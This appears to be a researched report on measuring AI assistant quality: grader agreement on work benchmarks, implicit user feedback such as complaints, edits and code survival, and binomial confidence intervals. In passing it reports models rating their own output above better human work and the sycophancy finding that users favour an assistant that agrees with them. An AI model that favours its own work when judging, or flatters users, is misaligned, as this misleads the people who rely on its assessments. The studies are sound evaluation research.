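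Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but that doesn't show that they agreed on which projects deserved to pass. Agents failed nearly every project in 2025, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Other checks are more reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every pass themselves, and when two of them regraded 50 random projects, they found no case in which an evaluator had wrongly failed the AI.

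They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and its faults become harder to spot. Evaluations averaged 11 minutes, partly because evaluators could stop once they found a fatal flaw. At a pass rate of 41%, random verdicts would agree only about half the time, so high agreement would then be much more informative.

Averaging many verdicts reduces the effect of random disagreement between graders, but a shortage of tasks is harder to overcome. Each occupation in GDPval has 45 comparisons per model, all on the same five tasks, and more graders wouldn't make those tasks more typical of the occupation.

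Differences in strictness don't average out either if each field supplies its own graders. In the survey, lawyers rated legal work, mechanics rated repair work, and nearly every answer had only one rater. Repair work had the highest acceptance rate, at 69.0%, almost 20 points above legal work. As with thumbs-up ratings, the gap could mean that the models are worse at law or that lawyers are harder to please because a flawed contract can be so expensive.

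Comparing the AI's work with a professional's reduces this problem, because a strict grader should be strict with both. But the result then also depends on how good the professional's work is. If the AI's slides and spreadsheets are equally good but the human slides are better than the human spreadsheets, the AI will win less often on slides.

Replacing the experts with a model would make the standard more uniform, but not necessarily right. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with GDPval's professionals 66% of the time, and agreed less often on work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Hong found that models also rated their own output above better work by people.

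### Tasks that researchers chose

Mazeika and colleagues excluded most writing, and Epoch removed its basic charts, because models were already good at both. That makes sense for tracking progress on hard work, but it removes successes, so a kind of work that AI does well can score badly because only its difficult part remains.

The choice of tasks also affects which model comes first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think fields should not be chosen by their share of the economy or by O\*NET's categories, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that test but was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. The choice of tasks could likewise change how writing, analysis and design rank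 against each other.

GDPval's tasks are also more clearly specified than ordinary requests. Graders considered 89% of its prompts well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A chatbot user who starts with a vague request can add the missing details in the next message, which GDPval doesn't allow. So a user could be right to give the fourth draft a thumbs-up even if an expert was right to reject the first.

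### Standards the user may not share

Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to look at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated the model's work "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of cases and preferred it to the professional's in 23%. In the remaining 48% or so, they considered it acceptable but not as good as the professional's. If an assistant lost 60% of its comparisons and the losses divided in the same way, its success rate against professionals would be 40%, but only about 17% of its work would be unfit to use.

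Mertens and colleagues' scale shows the same effect: 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and only 27% were better. A user who needs a quick draft may be satisfied with work below all three levels because she intends to edit it.

The grading method can favour one kind of work over another. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators for an overall verdict. Checklists suit data analysis better than design because many requirements of an analysis, such as a correct total, are easy to write down. Epoch graded with a rubric, which may have helped data analysis more than design.

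Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had to imagine a reasonable client, and they overlooked small faults if the freelancer's version had similar ones. This brings the standard closer to what a customer would want, but it still relies on an imagined client.

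## Do other traces of use say more than a thumb or a flag?

The sales manager never rates her chart, but she leaves other traces. She writes back to ask for percentage growth, copies the second chart into a slide, and returns the next day after her colleague finds the March error. A product can log such actions for every user, whereas very few users click a thumb. But the manager didn't intend any of these actions as a rating, so an analyst has to infer what each one indicates about the chart.

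### One trace, opposite meanings

| Trace | If the work was good | If the work was bad |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends after one answer | The user had what she needed | She gave up |
| The user asks a follow-up question | The answer made her curious | It left something out |
| She asks for another version | She wants several to choose from | The first was unusable |
| She copies the answer | She is about to use it | She wants another assistant to fix it |
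| She edits the draft heavily | It gave her a good start | It was mostly wrong |
| The text or code stays unchanged | It needed no changes | Nobody checked it |
| She returns the next day | The assistant helped | The job still isn't done |

How much a trace reveals depends on how much more often it follows good work than bad:

odds of good work after the trace = odds before × P(trace | good) / P(trace | bad)

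Suppose 80% of answers are good. If users end the conversation right after 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, an immediate ending raises the chance that the answer was good only from 80% to 83%. A written complaint can be far more informative. If users complain after 2% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a complaint lowers the chance from 80% to 29%. Without a complaint, the chance rises only to 83%, because most bad answers draw no complaint either.

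These ratios can differ between kinds of work. Users often want several options for an email subject line, so a request for another version is little evidence that the first was bad, but with a spreadsheet formula it usually means that the formula failed.

### What users write next

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' messages. Besides praise, they counted four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. In one of their examples, from data work, a user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot was incomplete.

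People recognise such feedback fairly consistently. Two annotators who checked whether each message contained any agreed with a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.25 for the completion flag. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out had none. A complaint rate from such a detector could differ between writing and data analysis simply because users word their complaints differently.

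Praise is rare and sometimes misleading as a sign of good work. Some of the conversations came from a site where people test chatbots against each other, and Liu and colleagues found users there praising a model to encourage it to produce harmful material.

With coding agents, it is hard even to tell whether a user is objecting or just continuing the work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a language model to make this distinction under detailed rules. Users' messages count as pushback if they correct the agent, stop it midway or change course because of what it did, but not if they only give the next step or information the agent couldn't have had. A question counts if it casts doubt on one of the agent's choices. The labeller therefore needs a record of what the agent had just done, since the user's tone isn't enough.

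A coding session can end well even when the user pushes back often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of all prompts. Yet a language model gave 87.5% of all sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Corrections seem to be a normal part of getting code right, so counting them measures the effort a result took better than its quality. PARADISE likewise counted repairs in telephone calls against the system, separately from success.

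The success scores also cover only the sessions that developers logged. Their average is 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 58.6 if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

### The dispute over complaints

If complaints point to real faults, they should help a model write better answers. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. It wrote one version from the original request alone and another using the first answer and the complaint as well. A reward model, which scores answers, then compared the two versions. On conversations from the testing site, the version that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and only 19% when it wasn't.

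Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the rewritten answers, again with mixed results. Training one model, Vicuna, on answers rewritten using complaints from WildChat raised its score on 80 short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On longer and harder questions, its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4. They concluded that feedback helps in understanding users but is noisy as a training signal. They suggest that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the stated request less closely.

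Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large and a small model revise the criticised answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision addressed the issue raised in the complaint.

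| Measure | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Issue fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge prefers the corrected answer when only that one fixed the issue | 34% | 54% |

The last row comes from a second test, in which the judge saw the request and both revisions but not the complaint. When only the revision informed by the complaint fixed the issue, a good judge should have chosen it every time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judging was harder on problems the models couldn't fix unaided. The judge also favoured style changes over content corrections.

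They repeated the experiment with faults they had planted. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition and deletes every account. Feedback that explained the fault raised the share of problems fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one. Even feedback that only indicated something was wrong helped a little.

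The planted faults give stronger evidence, because the right correction is known and human checks of the fixes had a kappa of 0.81. On the real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, from 63 cases, so some of the supposed fixes may not have been fixes, and the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer. The comparison also favours the informed revision, because the checker assessed whether each revision did what the complaint wanted, and only the informed one was written with the complaint in view. The experiments therefore show that a judge can miss corrections, but not how often it does so in real conversations.

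In an earlier step, Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would apply to anyone making the same request. A model judged that 48% of the complaints met this test. The rest were personal, such as one from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it must be vegan. This filter also matters for measuring quality, because a raw count of complaints would treat that user's change and a deleted database as equal failures. Personal complaints are probably more common in writing and design, where taste matters, than in calculations.

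### Estimating satisfaction from transcripts

Microsoft's SPUR method uses thumbs ratings to learn what satisfied and dissatisfied users write, then scores conversations that nobody rated. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and gives up to three reasons for each user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
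2. It condenses the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as negative feedback.
3. For a new conversation, it scores each sign from 0 if absent to 10 if it probably mattered a great deal. The total for dissatisfaction is then subtracted from the total for satisfaction.

SPUR, trained on about 400 Bing Copilot conversations, predicted thumb ratings with an F1 score of 75.4, where 100 means no errors. GPT-4 without the learned signs scored 68.3, but a simple statistical model came close to SPUR at 73.3. SPUR's clearer advantage is that a company can see which signs produced a score.

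SPUR predicts what a user would have clicked, so it can fill in missing ratings but can't find an error that the user missed. It also relies on the assumption that raters and non-raters express satisfaction in similar ways. Signs of satisfaction can be ambiguous. Lin and colleagues give follow-up questions as an example of satisfaction, while Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback.

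Signs learned on one product don't transfer well to another. On three sets of conversations about tasks such as making bookings, learning new signs improved F1 by an average of 13% over using signs learned from Bing Copilot. Signs that GPT-4 learned mostly from writing requests might likewise work poorly for data analysis.

Microsoft also ran simple detectors of gratitude and complaints on the live product for a week. Written messages contained less praise and more criticism than thumbs ratings did. A company that relies on thumbs alone may therefore get too favourable a picture.

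Later methods try to judge user satisfaction message by message. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found SPUR weak at this and did better by comparing each message with a list of signs, such as thanking the assistant or declining a suggestion. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also tests predictions for individual users. But accuracy scores can hide poor detection of unhappy users, because the standard tests for booking-style assistants consist largely of conversations with satisfied users, as *CAUSE* points out.

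The ChatGPT comparison of good and bad interactions also relies on a model to interpret users' messages. GPT-5 classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context, according to forklightning, co-author David Deming's newsletter. Solveo reports that good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. But when people judged interaction quality in the 149 conversations that Chatterji and colleagues used to check their classifiers, agreement was low (kappa of 0.13).

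Random errors in such a label would narrow the gap between self-expression and multimedia, so they can't explain it, but a difference in what users ask for might. National Review quotes the study's finding that requests for information or advice got better ratings than requests to produce something, both from the classifier and from users themselves. About 80% of multimedia messages ask ChatGPT to produce something, which may account for part of their low ratio.

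### Reading, copying and editing

Mouse and eye movements can predict which answer a user will prefer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded these movements as paid online workers compared answers from two chatbots. Models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding the movements raised accuracy to 64%.

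Reading habits varied widely, and some people barely read the answers. Mouse activity was most useful for long answers, partly because people had to scroll through them. Users had probably heard of the topics but didn't know them well, so they could easily have preferred the less accurate answer.

For writing tasks, edits can reveal more than a thumb or a flag because they show what the user wouldn't send unchanged. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI draft in 58% of them but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227. The acceptance rate is therefore 58% if starting from the draft counts as acceptance, and 25% if the clinician also has to keep that much of the text.

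The amount of text users keep from an AI draft can also be a misleading measure of its quality. In a trial covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians kept the pleasantries from AI drafts but changed the substance. They spent more time reading and no less time replying. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected apparent factual errors and also changed terminology, tone and structure. Counting changed characters can give more weight to replacing a friendly greeting, which may change thirty, than to correcting a dose from 50 to 5 milligrams, which deletes one.

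Expert editing removes serious errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that missing information is especially hard to spot, because the editor has to notice what isn't there. A lightly edited note may therefore still be incomplete.

### Code that survives

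A company can measure how much of a coding agent's work reaches the project. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of agent-written code ended up in a commit, the version a developer saves to the project's history. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a figure of 44% from an earlier and smaller release of the same data. Better agents could explain the increase, but so could different developers or less careful checking.

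SWE-chat also allows a direct comparison of survival with one aspect of quality, security. When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% when developer and agent shared the writing. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, about three times the 0.15 found when the writing was shared. The projects may have differed, and the scanner checks only security. Still, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that high survival may mean that users looked less closely.

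Tracking code for longer brings other problems, since a developer may change a line because it is faulty or because the feature worked and now needs extending. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and varied how they tracked and compared them. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code, and the choice of method changed only the size of the difference. In 15 of 22 analyses, developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works on its own, sooner than human code, but this held in only three once the calculation allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

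### Asking again later

A return visit may mean that earlier work was useful, but people also return to finish a failed job. They may also return for flattery, since participants in the sycophancy experiments said they were more likely to reuse the assistant that agreed with them.

A delayed question is more direct. A week after the sales manager makes her chart, the product could ask whether she used it and whether anyone found a mistake. By then she knows about the March figure. Suppose 300 users answer on the day and again a week later. If approval falls from 85% to 80% for writing but from 85% to 65% for data analysis, users missed far more faults in data analysis than in writing when they first rated the work.

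Because of the delay, fewer people will answer, and some will have forgotten which version they used. A user may also blame the assistant for a plan that failed for other reasons. Asking the same people twice at least avoids mistaking a change in who responds for a change in quality. But if nobody has discovered an error after a week, the work still counts as a success.

### Traces for each kind of work

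For writing, the most useful trace is the user's edits to the assistant's draft before sending it, once someone has separated factual corrections from changes of taste. Text that users leave unchanged is better evidence of quality in their own emails than in summaries of unfamiliar material.

In data analysis, a complaint that names the fault, such as "sales in March weren't zero", is strong evidence of an error, but a user copying a chart or keeping a formula is weak evidence that it is right. The security findings give reason for caution here, although they concern code in general. A company could rerun a sample of the calculations that users kept, and ask later whether anyone had to correct the figures.

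None of these studies compared traces of use in visual design work with designers' judgements. Which image a user downloads, and whether it appears in the finished flyer, would probably be better evidence of quality than how many versions she requested. She may request another version because a name is misspelt or because she wants a darker sky, so someone has to read the request to tell a fault from a preference. She may also download an image only because she ran out of time.

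Choosing the best trace for each kind of work makes the kinds harder to compare, because the figures then measure different things.

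## How should a confidence interval for a rate be built?

A company that counts thumbs ratings, completion flags or drafts sent unedited gets a rate from a sample of conversations, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method meant to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which the method actually does so is its coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of an occupation's work described earlier.

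### The binomial model

Suppose that x of n conversations are successes. The usual model treats each conversation as an independent draw with the same probability of success, p. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution:

P(x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The assumption of a single success probability p can hold even when some requests are much harder than others. If an analyst picks conversations at random from a large log, each pick has the same chance of success, equal to the success rate of the whole log. The assumption of independence is more likely to be wrong, since it fails when a few users supply many of the conversations.

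For the positive feedback share, n counts only the rated conversations. In the earlier example with 150 thumbs-up among 200 ratings, the margin of error is about 6 points. An analyst who used all 10,000 conversations by mistake would get a margin of less than 1 point.

A single conversation, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent conversations add, so the observed rate x/n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. But the standard error depends on the true rate p, which is unknown.

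### Six ways to calculate the interval

The **Wald interval**, or normal approximation, is the one in most introductory textbooks. In large samples, the observed rate p̂ = x/n falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wald interval uses p̂ in place of the unknown p:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 18 successes in 20 conversations, this gives 90% ± 13.1 points, or 76.9% to 103.1%. The upper limit is impossible.

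The **Wilson interval**, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, doesn't replace p with p̂. It includes every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 of that value's own standard errors. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error for 20 conversations would be 10.2 points, so an observed 90% would be 1.95 standard errors away, and 70% is just inside the interval. If the true rate were 98%, the standard error would be only 3.1 points and 90% would be 2.6 standard errors away, so 98% is outside. With z = 1.96, the limits are the two solutions of

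(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, and solving it gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For 18 in 20, the interval is 69.9% to 97.2%.

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is the success rate after adding z²/2, or about 1.92, to both the successes and the failures. The **Agresti–Coull interval** puts this adjusted rate into the simpler Wald formula:

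p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²)), where p̃ = (x + z²/2)/(n + z²)

This gives 68.7% to 98.4%. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) suggests an even easier version for students, adding two successes and two failures and then using the Wald formula. With the resulting 20 successes in 24, the interval is 68.4% to 98.2%.

The **Jeffreys interval** comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a distribution of plausible values for p and updates it with the data. The starting distribution is Beta(½, ½), which gives a little extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After x successes in n conversations it becomes Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. If every conversation succeeds, the upper limit is set to 100%, and if every one fails, the lower limit is set to 0%. The limits have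 no simple formula, but software can calculate them, and *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) lists them for samples of 7 to 30. For 18 successes in 20 conversations, the limits are 71.6% and 97.9%.

The **Clopper–Pearson interval**, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly and is often called "exact". Its lower limit is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many successes as were observed. Its upper limit is the true rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting that many or fewer. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, the lower limit is 68.3%, because 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time at that rate. The upper limit is 98.8%.

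The **bootstrap** uses simulation instead of a formula. A computer draws 20 conversations at random from the 20 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and calculates the success rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates as the ends of the interval. If 18 of the 20 observed conversations succeeded, the interval runs from 75% to 100%.

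| Method | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 850 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% | 82.8% to 87.2% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% | 82.7% to 87.1% |
| Agresti–Coull | 68.7% to 98.4% | 81.0% to 102.9% | 82.6% to 87.1% |
| Jeffreys | 71.6% to 97.9% | 88.3% to 100% | 82.7% to 87.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% | 82.6% to 87.2% |
| Bootstrap | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 82.8% to 87.2% |

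With 20 successes in 20, the Wald and bootstrap intervals both shrink to the single point 100%, which taken literally would mean that the assistant never fails. The Wald standard error is zero when p̂ is 100%, and resampling 20 successes can't produce a failure. Wilson's lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84, or 83.9%. Clopper–Pearson's lower limit is the rate at which 20 successes in a row have a probability of 2.5%, so p²⁰ = 0.025 and p = 83.2%.

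The Jeffreys lower limit of 88.3% is too high, and Brown and colleagues recommend replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson limit in this special case. The Agresti–Coull interval again extends above 100%, but an analyst can cut it off there.

With 850 successes in 1,000, corresponding limits differ by no more than 0.2 points.

### How often the intervals capture the true rate

Agresti and Coull calculated the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals, treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

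| Sample size | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The Wald interval fails more because of where it is centred than because it is too short. It is longer than the Wilson interval when the observed rate is between 15% and 85%. For 18 successes in 20, the Wald interval is centred on 90%, while the Wilson interval is centred on 83.6%, which allows for the chance that the sample was lucky.

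The Wald interval's coverage doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows. For a sample of 100, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 95.2% when the true rate is 10.6% but only 91.1% when it is 10.7%. By symmetry, success rates of 89.4% and 89.3% give the same two coverage figures.

When the true rate is 0.5%, which could be the failure rate of a very reliable assistant, the Wald interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 conversations but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. With 591 conversations, the interval for these samples reaches just above 0.5% and includes the true rate. With 592, it stops just below 0.5% and misses it.

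Brown and colleagues show that the Wald interval's coverage can fall to about 90.5% in very large samples, compared with a minimum of 93.8% for Wilson, even when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 10. The rule in many textbooks, which allows the Wald interval if both expected numbers are at least 5 or 10, is therefore not enough.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated the results of 80,000 language model tests with 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, captured the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This is close to what Agresti and Coull had calculated 27 years earlier. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one similar to Jeffreys did well. Bowyer and colleagues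 accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions.

The bootstrap works well for moderate rates and badly near 0% or 100%, so a July 2026 simulation by engineers at the job site Indeed is compatible with Bowyer and colleagues' results, although the two seem to conflict. In Indeed's simulation, the bootstrap's coverage was 95.2% with 100 inputs, 96.0% with 200 and 95.2% with 400. The simulated model always had a true accuracy of 70%, whereas Bowyer and colleagues let the true accuracy take any value from 0% to 100%.

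Indeed recommends the bootstrap mainly because the same procedure also works for averages of skewed quantities, such as response time, and for statistics such as kappa. That flexibility has no benefit for a simple rate. In one of Indeed's comparisons, with 200 inputs and five model runs on each, coverage was 94.7% for the normal approximation and 95.2% for the bootstrap, and the intervals were almost equally wide.

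### Is guaranteed coverage worth a wider interval?

Of the six methods, only Clopper–Pearson has coverage of at least 95% for every true rate, but its intervals are wider. For 18 successes in 20 trials, its interval spans 30.5 percentage points, compared with 27.3 for Wilson.

The argument for accepting that drawback is that a company has one true rate, so good average coverage across possible rates doesn't help if coverage is poor at that one. With 100 conversations and a true rate of 99.8%, for example, the Wilson interval's coverage is only 83.8%. Larger samples move this weak spot closer to 100% without removing it, and a very reliable assistant's rate would be in that range. In *A New Exact Confidence Interval for the Difference of Two Binomial Proportions*, Zieliński similarly considers the coverage of known methods for comparing two rates poor, and he proposes one that guarantees the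 stated level.

Agresti and Coull reply that most people who use confidence intervals care about how often a method is right over many uses, not its worst case. By that standard, Clopper–Pearson's 95% label is also wrong, since its coverage in small samples is typically 98% or 99%. With 20 or more conversations, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% for at most 1% of possible true rates. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on guaranteed coverage, and say that better exact methods exist even then.

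The best method depends on what the interval is for. On a dashboard of completion rates for a hundred work activities, some intervals will miss the true rate under any method, and narrower intervals are more useful, so Wilson is the better choice. If a company has to show that an agent deletes the wrong file in fewer than 1% of jobs, the rate is close to zero and a miss could have serious consequences, so Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee is worth having. The choice hardly matters in large samples with moderate rates. For 850 successes in 1,000 tasks, the Clopper–Pearson interval is only 0.1 percentage points wider than the Wilson interval.

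### What the published studies used

Tomlinson and colleagues used the bootstrap for Bing Copilot's positive feedback shares and the normal approximation for its completion rates. The choice of method made almost no difference for the feedback shares, because even with roughly 1,000 ratings, the fewest for any ranked activity, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points under any of the six methods.

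The samples for completion were smaller. The cut-off of 0.1% of chatbot use equals 100 whole conversations. Since a typical conversation counts as only a third of a conversation toward each of its user goals, the rarest goals in the ranking probably appeared in around 300 conversations. If 95% of those were complete, the Wald interval would be 92.5% to 97.5% and the Wilson interval 91.9% to 96.9%. This difference of about half a point might matter when comparing two activities near the top of the list, but it is tiny compared with the 18-point gap between the completion rates of media workers and designers.

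Sharma and colleagues used Wilson intervals in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They found that 0.048% of the conversations showed signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. Although the rate is tiny, it covers about 720 conversations, so the Wald limits would have differed by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

The choice matters much more for another of their results. They found no conversation in that sample in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. For zero cases, the Wald interval is 0% to 0%, even with 1.5 million conversations, while Wilson's upper limit is about one conversation in 390,000. With three cases, the Wald interval would run from −0.4 to 6.4 cases and the Wilson interval from 1.0 to 8.8. A large number of conversations therefore doesn't make the normal approximation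 safe unless the rarer outcome also occurs often enough.

### Comparing two rates

Checking whether the confidence intervals of two rates overlap is a common way to compare them, but it can miss a real difference. Suppose an assistant completes 850 of 1,000 writing tasks and 815 of 1,000 data analysis tasks. The Wilson intervals are 82.7% to 87.1% for writing and 79.0% to 83.8% for data analysis, which overlap by about a point. But the 95% interval for the 3.5-point difference is 0.2 to 6.8 points, which excludes zero.

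Overlap is misleading because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both samples had to be unlucky in opposite directions at once. That is less likely than one unlucky sample. For independent samples, it is the variances that add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂)

If two rates have margins of 2.2 and 2.4 points, the margin for their difference is about 3.3 points, not the sum, 4.6. If the two intervals don't overlap, the rates differ by the usual standard. If they overlap, one has to calculate the interval for the difference.

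The simplest interval for a difference is the Wald version, which adds and subtracts 1.96 of these standard errors. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, warn that it performs poorly unless the samples are large. Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and, according to NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a guide to statistical software, recommended one based on Wilson intervals. If the Wilson limits are l₁ and u₁ for the first rate and l₂ and u₂ for the second, Newcombe's limits are

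lower = p̂₁ − p̂₂ − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper = p̂₁ − p̂₂ + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit combines how much too high the first rate could be with how much too low the second could be. The upper limit does the reverse.

In small samples, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Suppose one version of an assistant completes 20 of 20 tasks and another completes 16 of 20. The Wald interval for the difference is 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, which suggests that the first version is better, but the Wald method treats the perfect score as having no uncertainty. Newcombe's interval runs from just below zero to 41.6 points, so the result is inconclusive.

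These formulas require two separate groups of conversations. If both versions attempt the same tasks, an analyst should compare them task by task, which cancels out the difficulty of hard tasks that tend to lower both scores. Suppose a new version completes 160 of 200 tasks and the old one completes 146, a difference of 7 points. Treating the results as separate groups gives a Wald interval of −1.3 to 15.3 points. If both versions completed the same 140 tasks, only the new one completed another 20, and only the old one completed another 6, the interval for the paired differences is 2.1 to 11.9 points.

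For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian comparisons, in which a computer draws plausible values for each version's rate and subtracts one from the other. The draws also give the probability that one version is better, which an ordinary confidence interval does not.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose a company wants to tell a completion rate of 80% from one of 85%. It uses the 5% significance level, so it will call the rates different if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It also wants 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a true gap of this size in 80% of samples. The true gap then has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the size of each group gives

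n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 conversations in each group. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many. For ratings, the company needs 900 rated conversations in each group, which requires many more conversations in total when only 2% of users click.

| Rates to tell apart | Flagged or rated conversations per group | All conversations per group, if users rate 2% |
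|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 45,000 |
| 80% and 82.5% | 3,800 | 190,000 |

An inaccurate completion flag also increases the sample size needed. The flag in the earlier example, which passes 60% of failures, would turn true rates of 80% and 85% into observed rates of 88% and 89.75%. Detecting that 1.75-point gap takes about 5,100 conversations per group instead of 900.

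### Which method to use

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they favour Agresti–Coull because it is easier to present and performs about as well. Agresti and Coull, in a comment on their article, say they would use Wilson in practice and keep their own method for teaching. Software calculates all these intervals equally easily, so Wilson is the best default at any sample size.

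The normal approximation is adequate once there are at least 100 successes and 100 failures, because the centre of its interval then differs from the centre of the Wilson interval by no more than about a tenth of the margin of error.

| Data | Interval |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 conversations | Wilson or Jeffreys |
| More than 40 conversations | Wilson, or Agresti–Coull by hand |
| At least 100 successes and 100 failures | Any of the six |
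| Few or no failures (or successes), at any sample size | Wilson, or Clopper–Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% |
| Difference between two separate groups | Newcombe |

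## What errors does a confidence interval leave out?

Suppose a company collects 10,000 thumbs ratings and 85% of them are positive. The usual formulas all give a margin of about 0.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 84.3% to 85.7%. But the formulas assume that the ratings are independent, come from a random sample of conversations, and are correct. When these assumptions fail, the true error can be many times larger than 0.7 points.

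### Several ratings from one user

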